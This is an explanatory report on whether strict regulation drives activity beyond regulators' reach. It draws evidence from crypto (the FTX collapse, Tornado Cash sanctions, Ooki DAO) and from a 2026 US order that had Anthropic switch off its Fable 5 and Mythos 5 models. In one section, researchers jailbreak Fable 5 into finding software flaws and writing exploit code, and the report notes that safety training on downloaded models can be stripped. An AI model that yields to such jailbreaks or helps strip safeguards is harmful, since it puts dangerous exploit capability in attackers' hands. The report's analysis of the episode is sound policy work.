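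Feinstein and Werbach acknowledge other limits. A few countries have imposed hard bans that did affect activity. Worries about American securities law led many projects selling new tokens to register elsewhere, and some exchanges that served American customers avoided listing certain tokens. A study of bitcoin and ether trading would miss these moves by firms. Consistent with this exception, Saggu, Ante and Kopiec (2025) later found significant adverse market reactions for the tokens that the SEC named as securities.

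The study also covers a period before decentralised exchanges were large, and it did not track where traders went. It still provides indirect evidence about moves to decentralised exchanges, because anyone who left an American company for one would have reduced that company's volume, just like someone who left for a company in the Seychelles. But the method covers only the days around an announcement, so it would miss a slow drift over several years.

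Dufouleur's study, which the Banque de France published in July 2026, helps with this last problem because it uses the dates on which rules took effect and follows prices for years afterwards. She recorded crypto regulations in 28 countries and compared bitcoin's price in 22 currencies with its price in dollars. Her measure of separation is

|local price × exchange rate ÷ dollar price − 1|

If a bitcoin costs $100,000 in the United States and the equivalent of $97,000 in another country, the deviation is 0.03. A large, persistent deviation means traders can't easily buy in one country and sell in the other.

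More regulation was associated with smaller gaps. Securities, banking and payment rules seem to have connected national markets to the world market, perhaps because people trusted the companies that operated under them. Partial bans, which mostly stopped banks from dealing in crypto, instead isolated the local market and were associated with lower local prices. Money-laundering rules were also associated with lower prices, which Dufouleur takes as a sign that some buyers had valued anonymity. She found these effects only in the long run, which may partly explain why Feinstein and Werbach found so little effect around announcements.

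Prices can't show who left or where they went, and countries may adopt more rules as their markets mature. Still, her results are hard to reconcile with the idea that regulation in general drives activity beyond regulators' reach. They also suggest that regulators could still restrict Bitcoin use effectively through banks, even though its inventor meant people to use it without them.

### What users did when FTX failed

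The collapse of FTX in November 2022 was an early and severe test of the insurance motive that crypto founders later stressed after the order against Anthropic. FTX, one of the three largest centralised exchanges, failed after its founders misused $9 billion of customers' money. The cause was fraud rather than regulation, but it gave users a strong reason to stop trusting companies, and decentralised exchanges offered similar trades at similar fees without holding anyone's assets.

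Ding and colleagues studied what people did next. They traced 32 million Ethereum addresses that had dealt with centralised exchanges, grouped them into about 8 million users, and analysed a sample of 400,000. They matched each person who kept more than half of their crypto on such exchanges with someone of similar wealth and experience who kept less there, then compared how the two groups' behaviour changed. They left out people with most of their assets at FTX, because those people's losses would have confused the results.

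The heavy users of centralised exchanges cut their transactions there by 22.6% in the month FTX collapsed, but their activity recovered within about three months. Their use of DeFi fell by roughly 20% relative to the comparison group. Among people who had never used DeFi, 8% started after the collapse and 44% became inactive. Those who stayed with centralised exchanges moved from small ones towards the largest, and towards those that published evidence of their reserves. The paper notes that neither size nor published evidence of reserves was a reliable sign of safety, and that FTX itself had been very large.

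The 20% fall is weaker evidence than it looks because it is a difference between two groups. It would appear even if the heavy users had changed nothing and the comparison group had traded more through DeFi. Contrary Research reports that trading on decentralised exchanges jumped by 79% that November, to $91 billion. By early 2023 the monthly average was about $72 billion. The most likely explanation is that experienced users traded much more for a few weeks while few new people joined.

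The tokens of decentralised exchanges rose sharply after FTX failed, as investors bet that many new users would join, but the exchanges' share of trading stayed near 10% until 2025. Using token prices to measure displacement would therefore have wrongly indicated that users had migrated.

Ding and colleagues attribute the low rate of switching in 2022 to a lack of knowledge. In a survey experiment, explaining how decentralised exchanges work, including their drawbacks, increased the share of people choosing one by 31.7 percentage points, while explaining why FTX had failed made no significant difference. Participants didn't have to actually switch, and those who expected switching to be difficult responded less. But the result means that the low rate could change. Better products and wider familiarity could raise it, which fits the growth in 2025.

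### When the law gives firms a reason to decentralise

We can infer little about developers from the evidence about users, because developers had a separate reason to decentralise. In several places, the law treated them better if they did.

In the United States, the reason is the "Howey test", which comes from a 1946 Supreme Court case. Under this test, people have bought a security if they put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others. Anyone who sells securities must register them or find an exemption, and registering means disclosing a good deal about the business. A token looks like a security if it gains value because a company keeps improving its product, but if nobody in particular runs the network, it is harder to say whose efforts the buyers are relying on.

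William Hinman, who then led the SEC division responsible for company disclosures, said in a June 2018 speech that a network might become "sufficiently decentralized" for its token no longer to count as a security, and that current sales of ether were not securities transactions. He was giving his own view, not announcing a rule, and he set no numerical test. Even so, developers now had something to aim for. A company could launch a network, publish the code, hand out tokens that carried votes and gradually withdraw from running it, a strategy the industry came to call progressive decentralisation.

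The EU wrote a similar idea into its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), which has applied to crypto service providers since the end of 2024. Its preamble says the regulation does not cover services provided "in a fully decentralised manner without any intermediary". Partly decentralised services are covered, and even one that is almost fully decentralised has the same duties as a service run by a single company. MiCA does not define full decentralisation, so a developer whose service is close to it can't be sure whether the regulation applies.

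American lawmakers have tried to replace Hinman's phrase with a proper test. Under FIT21, a bill that the House of Representatives passed in 2024, a network would not have counted as decentralised if anyone had been able to control it alone during the previous year, or if the issuer and its affiliates had owned 20% or more of the tokens. Its successor, the CLARITY Act, would put "mature blockchain tokens" (the term used in Crypto Valley Journal's *US Senate Banking Committee advances Clarity Act in 15-9 vote*) under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) rather than the SEC. The House version counted a blockchain as mature if no person or group under common control controlled it.

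The CLARITY Act has not become law. On September 15, 2026, it fell about ten votes short of the 60 it needed to advance in the Senate. MeriTalk's *House Democrats See Path to Reviving CLARITY Act in 2027* (2026) reports the vote as 49 to 50, while National Law Review's *Senate Fails to Advance CLARITY Act* (2026) reports 50 to 49. Two House Democrats said on December 1 that they hoped to revive it in 2027, when their party will control both chambers, but analysts at TD Cowen think progress is unlikely within two years. The dispute is mainly about the Trump family's crypto businesses, not how to define decentralisation. Without waiting for Congress, the SEC and the CFTC jointly classified 18 assets, including bitcoin and ether, as digital commodities in March 2026, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *CLARITY Act* (2026). The SEC has since proposed its own rules for selling crypto securities.

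Lawmakers gave decentralised projects this advantage deliberately. Securities law exists largely to stop insiders from exploiting information that investors lack, and that danger may well shrink when no insiders run the project. The same reasoning would not justify exempting an AI model that nobody controls, because the harm a model can do does not depend on whether anyone controls it.

Rewarding decentralisation also gives firms a reason to fake it. In *Decentralized Finance*, the law professor Kristin Johnson examined the industry's claim to have removed middlemen and judged that crypto firms "have not quite lived up to their promise". Economists at the Bank for International Settlements wrote in 2021 of a "decentralisation illusion", arguing that someone always has to make decisions that the code does not cover, and that power tends to become concentrated. A founding team may keep a key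 that lets it change the smart contracts, or it may hold enough tokens to win most votes because ordinary holders rarely take part. A group with 19% of the tokens would have passed FIT21's ownership test and might still have won nearly every vote.

Some of the record decentralised trading in 2025 took place on systems where identifiable people could still step in. Hyperliquid was one of the exchanges that analysts credited for that year's boom. In March 2025, a trader's manipulation of a small token threatened the exchange with heavy losses. The operators of the machines that run its network voted to remove the token and closed everyone's open positions in it, which a smart contract with no administrator could not have done.

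## Could governments still reach crypto systems that had no operator?

Tornado Cash, a service for hiding where crypto came from, ran on smart contracts that not even its creators could change. In August 2022 the US government tried to stop people from using it. The case is a good test of what a government can do about a system it can't order anyone to close. Researchers could measure what happened next because Ethereum's records are public.

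### How Tornado Cash worked

Anyone who knows a person's Ethereum address can see every payment to and from it. Tornado Cash is a mixer, which pools many people's money to hide where each payment came from. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 or 100 ether, in a smart contract along with a scrambled version of a secret. The user later withdraws the same amount to a new address by proving cryptographically that they know the secret behind one of the deposits, without revealing which one.

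A pool's privacy depends on how many people use it. If 1,000 people have each put in one ether, an observer has a one in 1,000 chance of matching a withdrawal to the right person, and if only one person has, there is no privacy. Thieves with a lot of money need an especially large number of other users. If a thief makes 100 deposits in a pool that holds 900 from other people, the thief's share is a tenth, but it rises to a half if 800 of the other deposits are withdrawn.

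Tornado Cash's developers gave up the power to change its pools in 2020, so the contracts will run for as long as Ethereum does. They kept some control over the parts around the pools. Most people used Tornado Cash through a website, and many relied on relayers, who submit withdrawals for a fee so that a new address needs no ether of its own. Holders of a token called TORN could vote on other parts of the project. In May 2023 an attacker seized control of those votes, but as Blockworks' *Hijacker’s Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* reported, users' deposits were safe because the votes had no power over the pools.

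On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury put the crypto mixer Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to deal with it. The Treasury said that people had used the mixer to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, which was close to the total that had ever passed through it. Elliptic, a company that traces crypto payments, could link only about $1.5 billion to crime.

### What happened to its use

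*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined Tornado Cash on Ethereum from January 2020 to December 2023. Average weekly deposits fell from 1,184 before the sanctions to 307 afterwards, and withdrawals fell from 1,093 to 341, a combined drop of about 72%. The number of new depositors fell by a similar proportion. The total value of TORN, Tornado Cash's token, reached a short-term high of about $40 million the day before the sanctions were announced, though it had been higher in the past. It fell about 60% within days and had not recovered by the end of 2023.

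Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone of the University of Zurich later studied a longer period and two more blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon. In *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025), they report that the number of transactions fell by more than 90% on all three blockchains within a month. They found no rebound after the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, but their data end that June.

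The 90% figure probably exaggerates the lasting effect, because it covers only the first month and its baseline looks too high. The Zurich paper gives a pre-sanction average of more than 3,800 deposits a week on Ethereum, but counts only about 202,000 deposits there in the mixer's whole history. Even if all of them were made in the two and a half years before the sanctions, the average would have been about 1,500 a week. The baseline seems to come from a busy period, so the New York figure of 72% is a better guide to the long-run fall.

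Neither study had a similar, unsanctioned mixer for comparison, and crypto prices had already fallen a long way by August 2022. But a general slump would not explain why use collapsed on three blockchains in the same week.

People left because the sanctions frightened the companies and volunteers around the contracts. The main website went offline, some centralised exchanges blocked payments linked to the mixer, and popular wallet apps disabled access or displayed warnings. GitHub, where the developers kept their code, suspended their accounts. Circle, which issues the dollar-backed token USDC, froze the USDC at the sanctioned addresses. Someone with enough technical skill could still use the pools directly, but few did.

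The sanctions also worked beyond the United States, affecting many people whom US law did not bind. BNB Smart Chain and Polygon have weaker American ties than Ethereum, yet use fell nearly as much there. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest that the same wallet apps serve all three blockchains, so one company's compliance rules applied on all of them.

Still, we can't tell from the fall in Tornado Cash use how much mixing stopped overall. Users may have moved to other mixers or swapped their money privately, and the Zurich researchers acknowledge that their data would not show this.

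### Did the money come back?

The two studies disagree about how much ether stayed in the pools. This matters because unclaimed deposits hide each user. Brownworth and colleagues found that balances dropped at first, then recovered, ending above their pre-sanction average in every pool except the largest, which takes deposits of 100 ether. Cristodaro and colleagues write that the Ethereum pools lost more than two-thirds of their value within 18 months and kept shrinking.

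The Zurich paper's own counts of deposits and withdrawals, which run to June 19, 2025, contradict this account. Subtracting one from the other gives the amount left in each pool:

| Pool (ether per deposit) | Deposits | Withdrawals | Ether left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35,379 | 31,240 | 414 |
| 1 | 66,211 | 63,267 | 2,944 |
| 10 | 60,073 | 58,542 | 15,310 |
| 100 | 40,088 | 38,794 | 129,400 |
| Total | 201,751 | 191,843 | 148,068 |

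The ether counts fit the New York account much better than they fit a two-thirds loss by early 2024. According to the text, the pools held more than 200,000 ether before the sanctions. If they started near that level, losing two-thirds would have left around 67,000. They would then have had to more than double to reach 148,000 by June 2025, but according to the paper they were still falling during that time.

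The New York result is also weaker than it sounds. Its pre-sanction average goes back to January 2020, when the pools were nearly empty, so that average is easy to exceed. On this measure, the three smaller pools together gained about 2,400 ether while the largest lost about 4,300, so the total fell slightly.

The Zurich abstract says that activity "partially recovered" once the sanctions ended, but the results section reports the opposite for every measure, and the conclusion says that none of them bounced back. The balances in the table could count as a partial recovery, though the paper doesn't describe them that way. For the number of transactions, the results section is more reliable than the abstract.

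By December 6, 2026, the pools held about 306,483 ether, according to CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026). This is well above the level before the sanctions, but the users who left may not have returned. In late 2025 a tracking service linked deposits of 25,000 and 112,978 ether to a single investor, according to an article on the crypto exchange MEXC's website. If that money is still there, it accounts for nearly 90% of the growth since June 2025, and it gives other users few additional people to hide among.

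### Who kept using it

A fall in total use could leave criminal use unchanged. In July 2022 Chainalysis, another tracing company, estimated that 23% of the money sent to mixers that year came from illicit addresses, up from 12% in 2021. If 23 of every 100 transactions through a mixer were criminal and only lawful users left, a 72% fall in use would leave 28 transactions, including all 23 criminal ones.

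The sanctions seem to have reduced use of the crypto mixer Tornado Cash, though they probably didn't end it. Chainalysis reported that the money flowing into Tornado Cash fell by 68% in the month after the sanctions. TRM Labs, a competitor, also found a steep decline but warned that criminals were still using the service. Both companies sell tracing and compliance tools to banks, exchanges and governments, so they benefit when customers worry about mixers. Outsiders also can't fully check how the companies decide that an address is criminal.

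Even so, the criminals who stayed were probably worse off. They had fewer lawful users to hide among, so investigators had fewer candidates to consider for each withdrawal. The sanctions did real harm by frightening away people who had done nothing wrong, but this was also part of how the sanctions worked.

### The people who process the transactions

Tornado Cash also depends on the people who run Ethereum. Builders first assemble users' transactions into blocks. A proposer, whom the network picks at random, then chooses one of these blocks, usually the one that pays most. Thousands of computers called nodes check the chosen block and add it to their copies of the blockchain. Any builder, proposer or person running a node could refuse to handle a sanctioned transaction.

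Brownworth and colleagues found that users cooperated most with the sanctions, and that other participants cooperated less the further they were from users. At first, most large builders kept including Tornado Cash transactions. On August 17, 2023, a federal court in Texas ruled that the Treasury could sanction smart contracts. By the end of that month, builders responsible for 89% of blocks had stopped including them.

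Proposers changed their behaviour less. Some never accepted a block containing a Tornado Cash transaction, which shows that proposers could refuse, but the two largest accepted such blocks throughout. The researchers did not see nodes trying to reject these blocks.

After the ruling, two firms, Titan Builder and Faith Builder, made more than half of the blocks that carried Tornado Cash transactions. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that Ethereum's resistance to censorship is "fragile". Yet Tornado Cash kept working. Their estimates imply that the share of blocks carrying its transactions fell by about two-thirds among the other builders but only by about an eighth overall, a drop that was barely statistically significant.

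Some simple arithmetic explains why one firm could make up for so many others. If willing builders make a share *s* of all blocks, chosen at random, a transaction waits on average for

1 / *s* blocks

Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds. Titan made 10.6% of blocks between February and December 2023, so a user relying on Titan alone would have waited a little under two minutes on average. If willing builders made only 1% of blocks, the average wait would be 20 minutes, and at 0.1% it would be more than three hours. The system was fragile in that it relied on few firms, but a government would have had to persuade nearly all builders, including small and foreign ones, to refuse transactions before the delay deterred a patient user.

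Brownworth and colleagues also asked why anyone took the legal risk. Blocks with Tornado Cash transactions earned lower fees than other blocks, even when the same builder made both, so the researchers attributed the refusal to cooperate to philosophical reasons. Inertia may also explain it, because filtering transactions takes a deliberate decision, and a builder who believed the sanctions did not cover block building had no reason to make one. The sudden change after the court ruling suggests that many builders had been unsure about the law rather than opposed to it.

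Ethereum's developers had planned to make such refusals harder with a tool, FOCIL. It would let a group of validators (the participants from whom the network draws proposers) insist on including transactions that builders had left out. Its backers withdrew it from the next upgrade in early December 2026 to free time for urgent security work, according to The Block's *‘Big comms failure’* (2026).

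### What the courts decided

A month after the sanctions began, six Ethereum users sued the Treasury, with Coinbase paying for the case. They lost in Texas in August 2023 but won on appeal. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, decided in November 2024, the Fifth Circuit held that the sanctions law lets the government block "property", which must be something a person can own. Owning something means being able to keep others from using it, and nobody can do that with a contract that is open to anyone and that no one can alter. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list the following March.

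The judges were interpreting an old statute, and they left it to Congress to update the law. A new law could forbid Americans to use a particular program without classifying it as property. In the meantime, the ruling gives developers a reason to make their contracts unchangeable, much as the Napster ruling gave programmers a reason to build systems they couldn't control.

Prosecutors also charged the developers. In August 2025 a Manhattan jury convicted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's three founders, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*. Prosecutors asked for an October 2026 retrial on those two charges.

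Storm asked the judge to acquit him on all counts, and she heard arguments in April 2026, according to Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*. His lawyers said that maintaining a lawful service doesn't make its developer an accomplice of criminals who use it, and that the prosecution would make publishing decentralised software a crime. The government replied that Storm had helped money launderers and profited from them. The judge did not rule that day, so the conviction stood and a second trial remained possible. Storm remained free on $2 million bail.

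A Dutch court convicted another founder, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to more than five years in prison. His appeal was still open in October 2025, when he said the court had ordered further investigation, according to Cryptonews' *Ethereum Foundation, Keyring Network Raise Funds For Tornado Cash Developers*.

These cases show that giving up control of the contracts did not protect the founders from prosecution, who had kept working on the parts that people used to reach the pools. The risk for future developers is less clear. Two weeks after the Storm verdict, a senior Justice Department official, Matthew Galeotti, said that prosecutors would not bring new unlicensed-transmitting charges over truly decentralised software whose developers had no custody or control of users' money. Like the appeal ruling, that policy favours developers who give up more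 control.

### Ooki DAO and the decentralisation illusion

In another American case, the founders said openly that they wanted to avoid regulators. Their company, bZeroX, ran a system that let people trade crypto with borrowed money. In 2021 it handed control to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members make decisions by voting with tokens. One founder told the members that when regulators asked the project to comply, there would be nothing it could do, because "we've given it all to the community". This is some of the clearest evidence in crypto of a developer decentralising because of regulation.

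It didn't work. In September 2022 the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, fined the company and its two founders $250,000 in a settlement and sued the group, by then called Ooki DAO. The agency delivered the court papers through a help chat box on the project's website and a post in its online forum. A federal judge accepted this and treated the DAO as an association that the agency could sue. Nobody came to court to defend it. In June 2023 the judge fined it $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered it to take down its website.

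The CFTC argued that anyone who had voted with the tokens was a member, and so could share the liability. One of its commissioners, Summer Mersinger, dissented, partly because this would discourage people from taking part in governance. Token holders who wanted to avoid liability would have a reason not to vote, even for measures to bring the project into line with the law.

Governments could reach Ooki DAO because its members still had decisions to make. Sirio Aramonte, Wenqian Huang and Andreas Schrimpf, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, wrote of a "decentralisation illusion" because they thought such systems nearly always leave some decisions to people. They argued that smart contracts, like ordinary business contracts, can't cover every possible event, so somebody has to decide what happens in the remaining cases. They also thought power becomes concentrated partly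 because the validators who already hold the most coins earn the most in rewards. The economists saw the people who govern these systems as a natural starting point for regulation.

The argument fits Ooki DAO well. It also fits Hyperliquid, whose operators stepped in when a trader threatened the exchange with losses. It fits Tornado Cash's pools less well, because they took in fixed amounts and paid them out again, a task simple enough for them to perform for years with nobody in charge.

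Nobody can repair Tornado Cash's contracts if the cryptography they rely on fails. In early December 2026 US officials said that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. Tornado Cash uses a mathematical structure called BN254 to check withdrawals. According to The Block's *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps* (2026), Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, wrote that BN254 was especially exposed, though he described his account of the attack as speculative. Days later he and a colleague told users to withdraw their money. A single forged proof could empty the pools. CoinLab reports that about 5,150 ether left within three hours of the warning, although no one had reported an attack.

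Developers of financial systems therefore face a trade-off. If they keep the power to fix a system, a court can order them to use it. Giving up that power means users have to trust that the system will never need fixing, which many people with a lot of money at stake won't do.

### A mixer compared with a downloaded model

A sanction on published model weights is unlikely to work as well as the one on Tornado Cash. The mixer became less useful to its remaining users when others abandoned it. Users of a downloaded model may lose some shared tools and advice as others leave, but the model gives the same answers however many people use it.

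A mixer also needs a live network. Every deposit and withdrawal must pass through a block builder, a proposer and thousands of nodes, and leaves a public record that investigators can study. Someone running a model on their own machine needs no one else to process the request and leaves no such record, so governments would have to look for other chokepoints, such as chips and large hosting companies.

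The people who are hardest to deter therefore matter more with AI. A sanction could persuade companies to stop hosting a model and most ordinary users to give it up, as happened with Tornado Cash. That left criminals using Tornado Cash with fewer transactions to hide theirs among, but a determined criminal with a copy of a model could still do as much with it as before. If a few such people could cause most of the harm, a 72% fall in use might reduce the danger very little.

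The trade-off over repairs is also weaker for downloaded models. Mixer users can lose everything they have deposited because of a flaw, so they have a strong reason to want someone in charge who can fix it. A flaw in a downloaded model, such as safety training that is easy to remove, may mainly endanger other people, and some users will consider it an advantage.

Action against developers may carry over to AI better, at least for future models. Arresting Tornado Cash's founders did not alter the pools, and prosecuting an AI developer would not recall weights already downloaded. But training a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than a small team needs to write a mixer. Investors and executives with that much at stake are likely to take it into account if a court sends a developer to prison.

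Decentralised inference networks resemble Tornado Cash more closely than a downloaded model does. They need owners who keep their machines connected, and those owners would have to choose, as Ethereum's builders did, whether to refuse certain requests. If each machine can run the whole model, a user needs only one willing owner, so refusals by others would delay the user rather than stop them. If the model is so large that it must be split among many machines, every part needs a willing owner at the same time, and far fewer refusals could stop the service.

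## What happened when the US government had Anthropic's models switched off in June 2026?

Evidence from crypto is only indirect. The closest thing to a direct test of how people react to strict rules on AI came on June 12, 2026, when the US government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic switched them off for everyone, and they stayed off for almost three weeks.

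The episode tests only part of the backfire argument. Most proposed AI rules would put lasting duties on every large developer, whereas this was a sudden order about one company's models. It gave people a reason to want protection against arbitrary orders, but it didn't make hosting a model more expensive by requiring testing or paperwork. Anyone who expected the order to end soon also had little reason to rebuild their software around a different model.

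### How a ban on foreigners became a shutdown

In April, Anthropic had given its Mythos model only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, these organisations used it to repair their own systems before attackers could get in. InfoQ (2026) reports that Mythos had found 23,019 issues, including 6,202 of high or critical severity.

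On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government early access to their most capable models. It adds that nothing in the order authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release.

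A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including the company's own foreign employees. Most of the detail comes from Anthropic, but a US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The directive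 didn't strictly contradict the executive order, which said only that the order itself created no licensing requirement. The department used its export-control powers instead.

Those powers explain why Americans lost access too. Under US rules, letting a foreigner use controlled technology inside the country can count as an export. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time. Checking its own customers would not have been enough. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that other businesses had built the models into their own tools and automated agents, so a foreigner could reach Fable 5 through another company's product. The law firm knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a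 particular AI model.

The government relented in two steps. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a select group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. DW reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in a letter seen by Reuters, said the controls were lifted because Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, deal with them and cooperate with the government.

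### The dispute over the jailbreak

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had persuaded Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model underneath, so only the safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release widely. If the safeguards were failing, a suspension was a cautious step, because the government could reverse it but might not have been able to undo harm caused by waiting. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable 5 to general release quickly.

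Anthropic objected that the jailbreak exposed only minor flaws and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law with a fair and transparent process. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, the order removed a capability that people could still get from a downloaded model.

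Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result. It says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong. But officials disputed its account of how serious the jailbreak was, according to a client note by Galaxy (2026), a crypto investment firm. Before the product returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests.

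Some observers suspected that the government wanted to punish Anthropic. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its model as a kind of weapon. The suspicion of punishment matters to the backfire argument even if it was wrong, because it strengthens the insurance motive.

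### Investors bought first

Bittensor is a network that rewards people with its own token, TAO, for contributing to AI projects. TAO rose about 30% in the 12 hours after the shutdown and reached about $283 on Monday, June 15. By June 18 it had fallen to about $236, still up 11% on the week, while bitcoin had slipped by 0.8%.

The gain did not last. TAO was at about $215 when the June rally began (Yellow, *Bittensor’s 28% Rally Turns Anthropic Curbs Into $300 Test*). According to two advertising features, it was at $211 around July 11 (*Bittensor Prognose 2026 nach Subnet-Verdopplung und Grayscale-ETF-Antrag*, 2026) and about $190 in late July (*Bittensor Prognose 2026, TAO fällt auf 190 Dollar vor der Grayscale-Frist*, 2026). A general crypto slump doesn't explain the first part of the fall, because bitcoin moved sideways in the month to mid-July (VanEck, *Mid-July 2026 Bitcoin ChainCheck*,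 2026). TAO recovered to $264.83 on September 7, but Bevah (2026), in *Top Reasons Why Bittensor (TAO) Price is Surging Today*, attributes the rise to technical upgrades, access through another exchange and more betting on the price.

Even the June peak was slightly below TAO's May 3 price of $285.70 (COINTURK, *Bittensor TAO'da yıl sonu hedefi $473.94 olarak açıklandı*, 2026). Large moves are also common. On April 10, TAO fell 19% during the day after a partner, Covenant AI, left the network and accused its leaders of centralised control, which a co-founder denied (Le, *Bittensor token TAO drops sharply after Covenant AI exit dispute*, 2026). If Covenant was right, Bittensor also has a chokepoint.

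Traders also showed little interest in Venice, the project that people could most easily have used that evening. Venice is an app for using existing open-weight models privately, and it already had customers. Its token rose by only 2% in the week to June 18, while the token of Akash, a small computing network, rose by 18% and Solana, a general-purpose cryptocurrency, rose by 4.3%. Galaxy attributed the rally largely to speculators.

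Shares in the open-weight developer Z.AI rose by more than 30% in Hong Kong on June 15. But Z.AI had just released a new model, GLM-5.2, and its shares had already multiplied since January, according to *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026).

### Was decentralised AI the remedy?

Zach Pandl, Grayscale's head of research, told clients that the shutdown showed the need for decentralised AI. Cointelegraph's *Anthropic shutdown makes a strong case for decentralized AI* (2026) reports that he expects demand for Bittensor to keep rising "as investors seek alternatives". Grayscale itself offered a Bittensor trust and a decentralised AI fund, both listed in GlobalStake's *TAO References* (2025), and by July 2026 it had also applied to launch an exchange-traded fund.

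The founders of Venice and NEAR saw the order as proof of what they had been saying, but they were offering ways to run finished models, a more modest aim than training new ones. Illia Polosukhin's plan for NEAR is to encrypt users' requests and process them on special hardware that hides the data from the machines' owners. He estimates the overhead at a few percent. He also told The Defiant that blocking a model is "trying to police the thought". Someone with that view would object to Anthropic's safeguards even if the government had not intervened.

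Crypto investors who were sceptical of decentralised AI mostly doubted that it could produce a competitive product that people wanted. Haseeb Qureshi of Dragonfly argued that scattered machines lose too much time communicating over the internet, and that their owners can't match the big companies' expensive datasets. Jesus Rodriguez said that decentralised AI had never found a product that enough people wanted. Qureshi also worried about what would happen if it succeeded, because he did not want North Korea to have Mythos.

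Galaxy noted that a company worried about losing a hosted model can, without any crypto, download an open-weight one and run it on its own servers, where the provider can't switch it off. This deserves some weight because Galaxy had a financial reason to favour crypto: it invests in the sector and disclosed that it might hold the tokens it discussed. Galaxy did see a further benefit in networks such as Pluralis, where no participant ever holds all the weights, so nobody can alter or withdraw the model later. But such a network works only while enough machines stay connected.

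### Did users leave?

People who lost Fable 5 did not have to leave the hosted companies. Anthropic's next-best model, Opus 4.8, stayed available, and so did OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Open-weight models were weaker but much cheaper. Gordon put DeepSeek's V4 roughly level with models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released in February and March. DeepSeek charged $3.48 for a million tokens of output from V4 Pro, while Fable 5 cost $50. (These tokens are the small pieces of text in which developers measure a model's work, and have nothing to do with crypto.)

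The most useful figures come from Vercel, whose AI Gateway passes developers' requests to many companies' models. Changing models there takes one line of code, so a reaction should show up quickly. The table combines three of Vercel's monthly reports: *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026), *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Volume is counted in tokens of text, and Vercel calculates spending from list prices.

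| Share of the gateway | April | May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight developers, volume | 11% | not given | 29% | 36% |
| DeepSeek alone, volume | under 1% | 17% | 22.6% | about 25% |
| Open-weight developers, spending | under 4% | under 4% | just under 4% | 8.6% |
| Anthropic, volume | 26% | 32% | 32% | 29.8% |
| Anthropic, spending | 61% | 65% | 61% | 65.1% |

Open-weight use almost tripled between April and June, but most of the increase came in May, before the order. DeepSeek accounts for the whole increase, gaining at least 16 percentage points in May and fewer than six in June. The May jump followed the launch of its V4 models, the cheaper of which cost between a twentieth and a fiftieth as much as comparable Anthropic models. Businesses were already trying to cut their AI bills. Galaxy's note describes large buyers keeping the best models for the hardest 10 to 20%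 of their work and sending the rest to open ones.

The open-weight share of the gateway's volume didn't obviously jump during the shutdown either. It was 28.4% on June 24, nearly two weeks in, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). This was about the average for the whole month. The share reached 62% by August 22, long after Fable 5 had returned. The rise could be a delayed effect of the shutdown, as some companies may have needed a month or two to respond. But Moonshot also released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K3, in mid-July, and the figures don't distinguish between the two possible causes.

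In June, Anthropic's share of spending fell by about four points, while OpenAI's rose from 13.3% to 16.1%. Customers may have moved some of their spending from one hosted provider to another. By July, Anthropic had regained its share.

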